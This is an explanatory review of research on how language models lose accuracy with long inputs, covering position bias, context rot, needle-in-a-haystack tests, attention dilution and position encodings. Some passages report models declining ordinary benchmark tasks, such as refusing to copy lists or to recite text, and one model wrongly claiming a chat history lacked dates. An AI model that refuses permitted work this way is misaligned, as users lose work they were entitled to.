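One way to estimate position bias is to put the same dummy passage in each position and record how much attention it gets there. Subtracting that amount from the attention a real passage gets in the same position gives an estimate of the real passage's relevance. Suppose the dummy gets 0.08 in first position and 0.02 in tenth. If an irrelevant passage in first position gets 0.09 and the relevant one in tenth gets 0.05, the irrelevant passage has more raw attention. After subtraction, the irrelevant passage scores 0.01 and the relevant one scores 0.03.

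When the passage containing the answer was in the middle of 20 passages, it was among the three with the highest raw attention only 21 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent by chance. After subtraction, it was among the top three 68 percent of the time. Rescaling the model's attention to match the corrected scores as it wrote its answers raised accuracy by 6 to 15 points when the answer was in the middle, across two small models and two sets of questions.

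Changing the weights improved the answers, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. The sum is only an approximation. In 72 percent of the pairs of passages tested, the passage that received more attention in one position also received more in another, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The method also needs an extra pass through the model for each position, and it doesn't explain why the model gives more attention to the beginning and end of the input. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the training text, the architecture or the training procedure could be responsible.

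### Training on two kinds of recall

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), whose paper is also titled *Lost in the Middle*, propose that the curve arises because training rewards two kinds of recall. Some text requires a model to use information from anywhere in the input, while other text mostly requires what came just before. They tested this by training two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, using tasks from research on human memory:

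1. In free recall, the model has to output the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally.
2. In running span, it has to output the last *n* words, with *n* drawn at random from 1 to 7. The last word is needed every time and the seventh from the end only one time in seven.
3. In the combined task, it has to do both for the same list.

Models trained on free recall remembered nearly everything but tended to start recalling from the beginning of the list. Models trained on running span recalled the final words best. The two GPT-2 models trained on the combined task produced the U-shaped curve, with lower recall in the middle.

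Running span rewards recency directly, but free recall doesn't favor the start of the list, so primacy needs another explanation. A recurrent network, an older design that also reads from left to right, showed primacy on free recall, but T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not. Attention sinks are early tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever they contain. Disrupting the attention layers in which the first token was a strong sink hurt free recall, most of all for the first word, and removed the U shape from the GPT-2 models' results on the combined task. It had no significant effect on running span.

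The experiment shows that a mixture of the two demands is enough to produce the curve in small models. It doesn't show that ordinary training text contains such a mixture, and its 64-word lists are far shorter than a context of 100,000 tokens. After the same combined training, the Llama model recalled nearly the whole list, although it tended to start from the beginning or the end. The curve therefore looks more like a compromise forced by limited capacity than the best response to the task. This account fits the attention measurements, since training could create the bias that Hsieh and colleagues found.

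### How large the effect is in newer models

*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane et al., 2025) tested six open-weight models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, placing a short relevant text at the start, middle or end of inputs that filled between 6 and 100 percent of the window. Until the input filled about half of the window, all six models were more accurate when the text was at the start or end than in the middle. Beyond that, accuracy at the start dropped to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. With a full window, accuracy was typically highest at the end and lowest at the start.

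They argue that the effect depends on the share of the window in use, which would explain why earlier studies disagreed. The GPT-3.5 results from 2023 don't fit this well. Twenty passages filled about 72 percent of the standard version's window and 18 percent of the extended version's, yet the two versions' scores differed by at most 0.3 points at any position. The advertised window may be a poor measure of the lengths a model has learned to handle.

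The same study compared reasoning with simple lookup. In one example, the input states that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The lookup question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian. Llama 3.3 70B got 74 percent of the reasoning questions right when it had answered the matching lookup question correctly, and 35 percent when it hadn't. When the lookup was correct, the position of the facts made little difference to reasoning accuracy for several models. Position therefore seems to affect reasoning mostly because models fail to find the facts.

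*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the 20-document test on newer models in October 2026, with 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions.

| Model | English | Average of English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
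| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Most models still did slightly worse in the middle, but chance could explain much of a two-point gap on 500 questions. These results are without extended reasoning. When the two DeepSeek models reasoned before answering, their accuracy was more even across positions.

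This test was easier than the original because its other documents were random, so few looked like plausible answers. Even so, the effect now seems small for large models that have to find one clearly stated fact. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) also found no notable difference in accuracy across 11 positions in a simple lookup task. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2, and there is little reason to expect them to do worse on such a simple test.

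*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a harder test of newer models, found that models from all six leading labs it covered lost accuracy when the evidence was buried. The test didn't hold input length fixed, so it can't separate the effect of position from that of length.

### Several facts at once

Agents often need to combine facts from different parts of the input. To fix a bug, an agent may need an error message from the last step, a function it read thirty steps ago and a restriction in the user's first request. Researchers disagree about whether accuracy depends on the distance between such facts or only on the position of each one.

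*Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker, Raut and colleagues, 2024) tested three older models on questions that needed two to four documents out of 20. The models generally did better when the needed documents were next to each other than when distractors separated them. But separating the documents also changes some of their positions, so this comparison can't fully isolate the effect of distance.

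Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, separated the effect of the documents' position from the effect of the distance between them. They divided 18 documents into beginning, middle and end, and placed the two documents needed to answer a question at various distances within one part or across two. On MuSiQue, a set of questions about linked Wikipedia facts, changing the distance within a part changed accuracy by 1.9 points on average, while moving both documents to another part changed it by 8.3.

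When the two documents needed to answer a question were in different parts of the input, accuracy was usually close to what it was with both in the worse part. Ministral 8B answered 29.7 percent of the questions correctly with both documents at the beginning and 18.7 percent with both in the middle. With one in each, it scored 21.5 percent, below the 24.2 percent average of those two scores. The researchers call this the weakest link effect. Telling the models which two documents to use raised accuracy at the end of the input by 5 to 11 points, so finding the documents was much of the problem. A version of Qwen3-8B that reasoned before answering did as well with all 18 documents as with only the two it needed, but wrote about six times as much.

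*Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on inputs of about 32,000 tokens that contained ten relevant items. On tasks that involved finding table rows or Wikipedia passages, the larger models did about equally well wherever the ten items were, as long as they were together. Accuracy fell as the items moved apart, steeply at first. The weakest link effect can't explain this drop, because the items weren't moving into weaker positions.

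Both studies may be right, because Zhang and colleagues tested only two to four facts in much shorter inputs, where the facts can't be very far apart. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, using a larger model greatly reduced the effect of position but did little to reduce the effect of distance between facts. Distance is the bigger concern for agents, since their evidence is usually scattered. However, the models Tian and colleagues tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

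### An instruction given twenty steps ago

An agent's history starts with the system prompt, the tool definitions and the user's first request. The middle is mostly files, test logs and earlier attempts, and the end is the latest tool result. If the user said twenty steps ago not to change the database schema, and each step adds 1,750 tokens, about 35,000 tokens now follow that instruction. In a context of 119,000 tokens, the median in the developers' logs, the instruction is about 70 percent of the way through. After another forty steps, it will be 44 percent of the way through.

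The instruction was at the end of the input when the user gave it, so it had the advantage of recency until later text left it in the middle. It is unlikely to gain the advantage of primacy. In the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 had already lost most of that advantage when the answer was in fifth place out of 20. The history would have to reach 1.7 million tokens, more than most current windows hold, before the instruction was in its first twentieth.

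The position effect should lower a large current model's accuracy only slightly, perhaps by a few points, but small losses add up over a long task. If an agent had an independent 2 percent chance of overlooking an instruction at each of 50 steps where it mattered, it would have a 64 percent chance of overlooking it at least once.

This prediction is weak because the tests differ from an agent's work in two ways. An agent's history gets longer at every step, so position and length change together. Each test also ends with a question that indicates which information to look for, but nobody asks the agent about the schema before it edits a file, so the model has to recognize by itself that the instruction applies.

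Position alone can't explain how well models follow instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points, with requirements to include something. By turn 25, models followed prohibitions stated at turn 2 less reliably but still followed the requirements, even though both were near the start of the conversation, where primacy should have helped them equally. One likely reason is that each time a model follows a requirement, it adds a fresh example near the end of the history, while following a prohibition adds none. The paper gives more weight to the growing competition for attention.

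Similar failures occur in other agents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes web agents that stop following early constraints such as "new only" or "use main branch" as the task goes on. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm that must avoid an obstacle mentioned near the start of a conversation several hundred steps long. A stronger model didn't remove the risk, so the system stores the obstacle's location outside the conversation, and a tool checks each route before the arm moves.

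A cheaper remedy is to repeat the instruction near the end of the history. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), making a formatting instruction more prominent raised compliance by 13 to 21 points when the prompt also contained a long news article. The tests used single responses, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. Adding a reminder at the end leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the prefix cache still works. A 50-token reminder every twenty steps would make the history about 0.14 percent longer.

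## How accuracy falls as the input grows

Context rot is the drop in accuracy that occurs when the input grows but the question and the information needed to answer it stay the same. The lost-in-the-middle effect appears even when the input length is fixed.

To test for context rot, a tester takes one question and one relevant passage, surrounds the passage with increasing amounts of other text, and records how often the model answers correctly at each length. If the passage starts at token 5,000 of a 10,000-token input, adding 90,000 tokens at the end moves it from the middle to the first twentieth, where many models do better. That gain could hide a loss from the extra length, so a careful tester tries several relative positions at each length and averages the results.

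The task must also stay equally hard as the input grows. Adding up a thousand numbers takes more work than adding up ten, so a lower score on the longer list may be unrelated to how well a model handles long inputs.

Effective context length is the longest input at which a model still meets a stated accuracy on a stated task. Unlike the context window, which is fixed for a given model, it varies with the task and the required accuracy. Suppose a model answers 95 percent of questions correctly at 50,000 tokens, 82 percent at 100,000 and 60 percent at 200,000. Its effective context length is 100,000 tokens for a required accuracy of 80 percent and 50,000 for 90 percent.

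### Finding a planted sentence

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Kamradt published in 2023, the tester inserts a short statement (the needle) into a long document about other things (the haystack) and asks the model a question about the statement. The question and the needle are the same at every document length, so the test isolates the effect of length well.

But the needle is easy to find by matching words, because the question usually repeats its wording. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduces a harder test based on novels, points out that the needle is also unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to retrieve. By mid-2025 the leading models had near-perfect scores, and according to Chroma, people often took this to mean that models handle long inputs as well as short ones.

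RULER (2024) extends the simple needle test to 13 synthetic tasks. Some use several kinds of needle, and others require information from the whole input, such as finding the most common words in a long list. The needle tasks stay about as hard as the input grows, but a longer list has more words to count, so a lower score on the counting tasks could come from the extra work. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published scores, lists RULER scores at 128,000 tokens of 94.4 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 81.2 percent for GPT-4, both old models. The newer Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is nearly perfect up to that length. Simple needle tests and RULER are therefore close to solved, at least up to 128,000 tokens.

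### Questions that share no words with the answer

In NoLiMa (2025), the model can't find the needle by matching words from the question. One of the test's questions is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki and use that fact to link the needle to the question. The question and needle stay the same as the haystack grows, so this test also isolates the effect of length.

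The original tests covered 12 models with windows of at least 128,000 tokens, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some models were considerably less accurate at only 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the window or less, ten of the 12 were only half as accurate as they were on short inputs.

Newer small models have the same problem. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two of them on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task called QA-1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each input length.

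| Model | Test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B keeps at least half of its 4,000-token accuracy up to about 16,000 tokens, and Qwen3-4B does so up to about 8,000. On QA-1, both models keep more than 80 percent of their starting accuracy at 64,000 tokens. The paper's own method, which adjusts how the model encodes token positions, raises Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score to 56.5 percent at 4,000 tokens and 29.1 percent at 32,000, but the model still loses about half of its accuracy over that range.

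Chroma calculated that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require outside knowledge, such as where a museum is, so a wrong answer may come from missing knowledge instead of a failure to find the needle. Missing knowledge can't easily explain why accuracy falls as the input grows, though, since a model's knowledge is the same at every length.

Because a model can also answer correctly by guessing, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) rebuilds NoLiMa so that the model must cite the needle as evidence. Its inputs run up to a million characters, or about 250,000 tokens. One version adds a second statement that conflicts with common knowledge, to test whether the model relies on the text or on what it learned in training.

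### Chroma's experiments

In July 2025, Chroma published experiments on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and members of the Qwen3 family. For the needle tests, it tested every combination of needle and haystack at 8 input lengths and 11 needle positions, for a total of 194,480 calls. The inputs ran up to each model's full window, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks the relevant passages out of a large collection so that the model reads only those. It benefits if customers believe that long inputs work badly, so its conclusions call for some caution. But it published the code for all of its experiments, so anyone can repeat them, and NoLiMa had already found a similar decline.

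The first experiment varied how closely the needle matched the question. For a haystack of Paul Graham's essays, one question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" Chroma wrote eight needles that answered it, some in words closer to the question's than others, and did the same for a question about search software in a haystack of research papers. It measured similarity with embedding models, which turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The needles for the essays scored from 0.445 to 0.775, where 1 is the highest possible score.

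On short inputs, the stronger models did well even with the needles least similar to the question. As the inputs grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the others. The questions can't have been too difficult, because the same models had answered them correctly on short inputs. This matters for agents because there is often only a loose match between what they are looking for and the text they need. For example, the message from a failed test may share hardly any words with the line of code that caused the failure.

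The second experiment added distractors. In the true needle, the classmate's best tip was to write every week. The four distractors were a tip credited to a professor, the classmate's worst advice, a statement about a classmate from high school, and advice the writer no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered accuracy, all four lowered it further, and the drop grew with input length. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. Claude models often replied that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one. Failed attempts and outdated files in an agent's history can act as distractors too.

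Chroma then tested whether needles are harder to find when they resemble the haystack. When the haystack was essays, models found needles about research papers more easily than needles about writing, as one would expect. When the haystack was research papers, models found both kinds about equally well, although the two kinds differed more in how closely they resembled the haystack. Chroma concluded that two topics are too few to settle the question.

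Chroma put the haystack's sentences in random order, and all 18 models did better on the shuffled version than on the original. This is surprising, because a stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay than in a jumble. Chroma offers no firm explanation. If the result holds generally, tests with jumbled filler underestimate context rot in ordinary documents and code, which are coherent.

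The content of the filler affects accuracy in other tests too. In Latent List, a model works out the result of a fixed number of operations on a list in a Python program, and the tester adds irrelevant code to make the program longer. Extra operations that cancel each other out lower accuracy more than extra print statements do.

For a more realistic test, Chroma used 306 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. Each model answered every question twice, once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300). Every model did much better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering raised both scores but didn't close the gap. The Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they declined to answer. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes,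 Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did.

This comparison tests two things at once, because a model with the full history has to find the relevant parts before it can reason about them. Finding them may not be the only problem, since *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that length lowers performance even when retrieval is perfect.

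In the last experiment, models had to copy lists of 25 to 10,000 words that were all the same except for one, such as a single "apples" among thousands of "apple". Chroma scored each copy by edit distance, the number of changes needed to make it match the original, adjusted for length. Every model's scores fell as the lists grew, and models placed the odd word correctly most often when it was near the start. Many models kept writing until they reached their output limit. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89 percent of the tasks, in one case citing copyright, and Qwen3-8B sometimes stopped copying and wrote about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

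The copying test is weaker evidence of context rot than the others because the output grows along with the input. If a model had the same small chance of departing from the text at every word, longer copies would score worse even if length had no effect on how well it read the input. The needle and distractor experiments don't have this problem and are the study's best evidence that length alone lowers accuracy. All 18 models are now more than a year old, so the size of the effect may be different in newer models.

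### Telling near-identical requests apart

In MRCR v2, which OpenAI released, the model reads a long conversation in which the user has asked for many short pieces of writing. Eight of the requests are the same, such as a request for a poem about the sea, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one, such as the third. The model can't find the right response just by matching words, because all eight look alike, so it has to keep track of their order.

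The number of candidates stays at eight, so choosing between them doesn't get harder as the conversation grows. But the added text consists of similar requests and responses, so a longer conversation also has more distractors. MRCR v2 therefore measures the combined effect of length and distractors. It is less precise than a needle test but closer to an agent's history, where the model may have to tell the current version of a file from seven earlier ones.

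OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, show how the decline speeds up, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*.

| Input length (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|
| 4K to 8K | 97.3% |
| 8K to 16K | 91.4% |
| 16K to 32K | 97.2% |
| 32K to 64K | 90.5% |
| 64K to 128K | 86.0% |
| 128K to 256K | 79.3% |
| 256K to 512K | 57.5% |
| 512K to 1M | 36.6% |

The effective context length of GPT-5.4 on this test is about 64,000 tokens at a threshold of 90 percent, 128,000 at 80 percent and 512,000 at 50 percent. The survey repeats an estimate that models can typically use 60 to 70 percent of their advertised window. For GPT-5.4, whose window is about a million tokens, that would be true only at a threshold below 57.5 percent. At the 80 percent threshold, GPT-5.4 can use about an eighth of its window.

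GPT-5.2 scored within 2.3 points of GPT-5.4 at every input length tested on both, but its results stopped at 256,000 tokens, the limit of its context window. A smaller window can make a model look more reliable because nobody can test it at the lengths where it would fail.

The survey also collects scores for other models from the first months of 2026. In the next table, each GPT-5.4 score covers a range of input lengths that ends at the stated length.

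| Model | 256K | 1M | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 76.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3% | 65.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 36.6% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 32.6% | Context Arena |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | 24.5% | Context Arena |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 18.5% | Anthropic |

A model that found all eight responses but picked one at random would be right 12.5 percent of the time, so Sonnet 4.5's scores are little better than guessing. Opus 4.6, released less than five months later with the same million-token window, scored four times as high at that length.

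Small differences between the companies' scores mean little because the testers used different amounts of reasoning and different ways of averaging. Published scores for GPT-5.2 at 256,000 tokens, for example, range from 63.9 to 77.0 percent. These differences in testing can't explain a gap of 40 points at a million tokens. By early 2026, the best models were close to solving MRCR v2 at 256,000 tokens, but none had solved it at a million.

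### Following a graph

A model can pass a needle test by finding one sentence, but in GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, the answer depends on connections spread over the whole input. The input lists one-way links between nodes named with random strings of characters. In the "parents" task, the model has to list every node that links directly to a given node. In the breadth-first search (BFS) task, it starts from a given node and follows the links outward, level by level.

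If the links are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, one step from A leads to B and C, and two steps lead to D and E. A model that misses the link from A to C also misses E, so an early mistake causes later ones. The parents task is easier because it doesn't require following a chain of links.

The score is F1, which combines the fraction of the model's listed nodes that are correct with the fraction of the correct nodes that it listed. If ten nodes are correct and the model lists eight of them and no other nodes, the two fractions are 1 and 0.8, and F1 is 0.89.

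Chroma points out that GraphWalks gets harder with length because a longer input means a larger graph. A lower score at a million tokens than at 256,000 could come from the length, the additional links to follow, or both. Comparing models at the same length is still fair, since they all get the same graphs.

At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71.1 on the parents task and about 40 on BFS, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*. By June 2026 the scores were much higher. The website Agentpedia gives the BFS results from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards:

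| Model | BFS at 256K | BFS at 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents task at a million tokens, so that task is nearly solved, but BFS at that length is not. According to jc-aiwiki, the Mythos 5 scores are averages of five trials at the maximum effort setting. A model that reasons less would probably score lower.

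### Scores for the newest models

Developers change the tests they report so quickly that scores for successive models are hard to compare. For example, Anthropic publishes reports called system cards with its new models. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, has results for both MRCR v2 and GraphWalks. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, from June, covers GraphWalks. The same section of the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, contains only ProgramBench, a programming benchmark.

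In ProgramBench, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 percent of the hidden tests, Fable 5 86.3 percent, and Opus 5 85.4 percent. Some runs filled the whole million-token window, and Anthropic considers the benchmark a strong measure of long-context coding.

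This benchmark is good evidence that agents can do useful work over very long sessions, but poor evidence about context rot. The input length depends on the program and on how the agent works, and larger programs are also harder to rebuild. An agent that programs very well but uses long inputs badly could get the same score as a weaker programmer that uses them well.

The MRCR v2 scores above are from before the Claude 5 models. The best BFS score at a million tokens roughly doubled between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, so MRCR v2 scores have probably risen too. However, the MRCR score of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another recent model, still falls steeply beyond 256,000 tokens.

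Models are still far from solving realistic tests that combine long inputs with difficult reasoning. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, models answer questions that insurance and healthcare professionals might ask about long, fragmented medical records. An answer passes only if it is complete and does not contradict the record. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 43.9 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7 percent.

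The models fail in different ways. Sonnet 5.5 gave complete answers most often, 64.8 percent of the time, but only 41.7 percent of its answers passed, so about 23 percent were complete but contradicted the record. GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy, at 98.9 percent. If that is the share of its answers without a contradiction, more than half must have been incomplete, or it would have had the highest pass rate. These results don't isolate the effect of length either, because combining evidence from scattered records would be difficult even in a short file.

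## What causes the fall in accuracy

At least five things could make a model less accurate as its input grows. It may fail to find the information it needs, or find it and be misled by related text. Length itself may reduce accuracy, whatever the extra text contains. The task may get harder as the input grows. In a long agent run, early mistakes may lead to later ones. Several of these can act at once, so testers can't tell them apart by only comparing short and long inputs and have to change one factor at a time.

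| Candidate cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the information | Ask the model to quote the text it needs | It can't |
| Distraction by related text | Replace that text with blanks of the same length | Accuracy recovers |
| Sheer length | Hide the extra text from the model but keep its length | Accuracy stays low |
| A harder task | Lengthen the input without adding work | Accuracy holds |
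| Accumulated errors | Correct the model's earlier mistakes and keep the history as long | Accuracy recovers |

Harder tasks can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also falls in needle tests, where the task stays the same as the input grows. In Chroma's tests, distractors lowered accuracy more in long inputs than in short ones. Neither result shows whether length is harmful when nothing distracts the model and it can find everything it needs.

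### When the model can quote what it needs

Du, Tian and colleagues tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. At first, the filler came from Paul Graham's essays. In a separate run, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question, and only exact copies counted.

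The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a context window of 128,000 tokens. In the first task, the model is given the values of 50 variables and has to add three of them.

| Task | Correct answers, no filler | Correct answers, 30,000 tokens of filler | Exact copies, no filler | Exact copies, 30,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 96.0 | 11.0 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
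| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.8 | 75.5 | 99.1 | 89.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 63.2 | 39.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 9.7 | 100.0 | 89.2 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the model copied the text as reliably as before, but its accuracy fell by 24 points. Much of the decline came early. With 7,500 tokens of filler, accuracy on the addition task had already fallen by 59 points, while the rate of exact copies had fallen by only 8.

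The essays might still have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. In one example, the evidence was that x1 is 100 and x2 equals x1, and the question asked for x3, which is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces in the middle, the model restated every fact correctly, worked out that x2 was 100, and then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2. In another test, they masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it, but kept the evidence and the question the same distance apart. Finally, they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the question came right after it. The next table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

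| Task | Essays in between | Spaces in between | Masked text in between | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| School mathematics | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Programming | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |

Mistral-7B lost between 8 and 66 points across the same conditions. Essays did more harm than spaces in every row, so distraction matters. But accuracy also fell with masked text, which can't distract the model and changes only the distance between the evidence and the question. Accuracy fell as well when spaces were placed before the evidence, which keeps that distance the same but adds 30,000 tokens that compete for attention. This suggests that distance and the number of tokens are separate problems, although the spaces may also have done harm because such input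 is rare in training.

"Perfect retrieval" is a slight overstatement, because a model that can copy a passage on request may still fail to use it when it isn't asked to copy it. The prompt for the multiple-choice questions ended with "The correct option is", so the model had to answer at once, whereas a model that is copying can go back to the evidence for each token it writes. Du and colleagues propose that the model first copy out the relevant text, then solve the problem from the copy alone, which could help whether or not retrieval is at fault. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the context, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent.

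The paper's claim covers five models, but only the two small ones took the copying test, because the commercial models sometimes refused to recite. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 and gained 6 on school mathematics. Claude lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions, scoring about 15 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A model that only read the questions badly would score higher, so refusals or badly formatted answers probably account for some of the loss. Claude's results for the addition and programming tasks are identical to the decimal, which looks like a transcription error. The team ran each experiment only once. The evidence that length alone reduces accuracy is therefore strong for the two small models, which date from 2024, and weak for the larger ones.

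### Attention spread over more tokens

Attention weights add up to one, so each additional token takes a share. Suppose that the one useful token scores m points higher than each of the N − 1 others. Its weight is then

eᵐ ÷ (eᵐ + N − 1)

If the useful token's attention score is 7 points higher than every other token's, it gets 52 percent of the attention among 1,000 tokens, 10 percent among 10,000 and 1 percent among 100,000. To get half of the attention, it would need a lead of 6.9 points among 1,000 tokens and 11.5 points among 100,000. Researchers call this decline in its share attention dilution.

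The same arithmetic explains why related text does more harm than irrelevant text. A distractor that scores only one point below the useful token gets 37 percent as much weight, so ten such distractors together get 3.7 times its weight. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) proves more generally that severe dilution is unavoidable when many tokens score nearly as high as the useful one. It also cautions that less dilution doesn't guarantee better answers.

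*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured dilution directly. The researchers trained models of 345 million parameters on contexts of 8,192 tokens and tested them on longer ones. In the model with full attention, the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how widely they spread, rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. That is like going from an even split among 85 tokens to an even split among about 1,200. Without retraining, the researchers then multiplied the queries by a factor that grew slowly with position, which sharpens the weights. This halved the rise in entropy, and the model recovered most of its accuracy on two retrieval tasks at 32,000 tokens, including the harder one, where it had scored 4 percent before the change.

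Dilution can't be the only cause, although an intervention like this is much better evidence for it than a correlation. Masked tokens get no weight, so dilution can't explain the losses with masked text. Hu and colleagues also tested two sparse designs that select a fixed number of text blocks for each query. Attention stayed concentrated in both, but one of them, Native Sparse Attention, found a single planted fact in only 9 percent of 128,000-token inputs, while the other, HiLS, found it every time. They differed in which blocks they selected, and a model can concentrate its attention on the wrong ones. At 64,000 tokens, the selector in HiLS ranked the right block first in at least one layer for 98 percent of the facts, compared with 10 percent for the selector in Native Sparse Attention.

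### Positions the model has rarely seen

Attention on its own ignores word order, so a model needs some way to mark positions. Most open-weight models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the score depends on what the two tokens are and how far apart they are. The pairs rotate at very different speeds. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) reports that in a typical setup, the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 full turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

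The slow pairs cause errors when the input is longer than the training length. A pair that turned by at most 30 degrees in training turns by up to 60 when the context doubles, and the model was never trained on such angles. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the full-attention model with RoPE found a planted fact every time at 8,000 tokens and never at 16,000. A method called YaRN, which slows the rotations and sharpens attention, raised its accuracy to 99 percent at 16,000 tokens and 44 percent at 128,000 without retraining. HiLS did best when the researchers stopped the slowest pairs from rotating. It still found the planted fact in 99 percent of inputs at 512,000 tokens, 64 times its training length. So at least for simple lookups, a model with suitable attention and position encoding can handle far longer inputs than it saw in training.

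Removing position encoding altogether didn't help, because the model learned positions anyway. As the version of HiLS without position encoding trained on short texts from step 10,000 to step 30,000, its accuracy rose from 82 to 89 percent at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42 to 1 percent at 128,000. Over the same period, it became easier to determine a token's absolute position from the model's internal activity.

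Commercial models are rarely used beyond the lengths their developers trained them for, and their accuracy falls well before that. Wu and colleagues argue that RoPE also causes problems within the trained length. Its fast-rotating pairs let a model tell neighboring positions apart, but over long distances they act like noise in the scores. When these pairs strongly influence the scores, the noise can flip a preference, so that a query about a country scores "chair" above "France" at one distance and below it at another. Reducing their influence limits the noise, but then moving a token by one place hardly changes its score, and the model can fail to distinguish token order. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison must have one of these problems beyond some context length.

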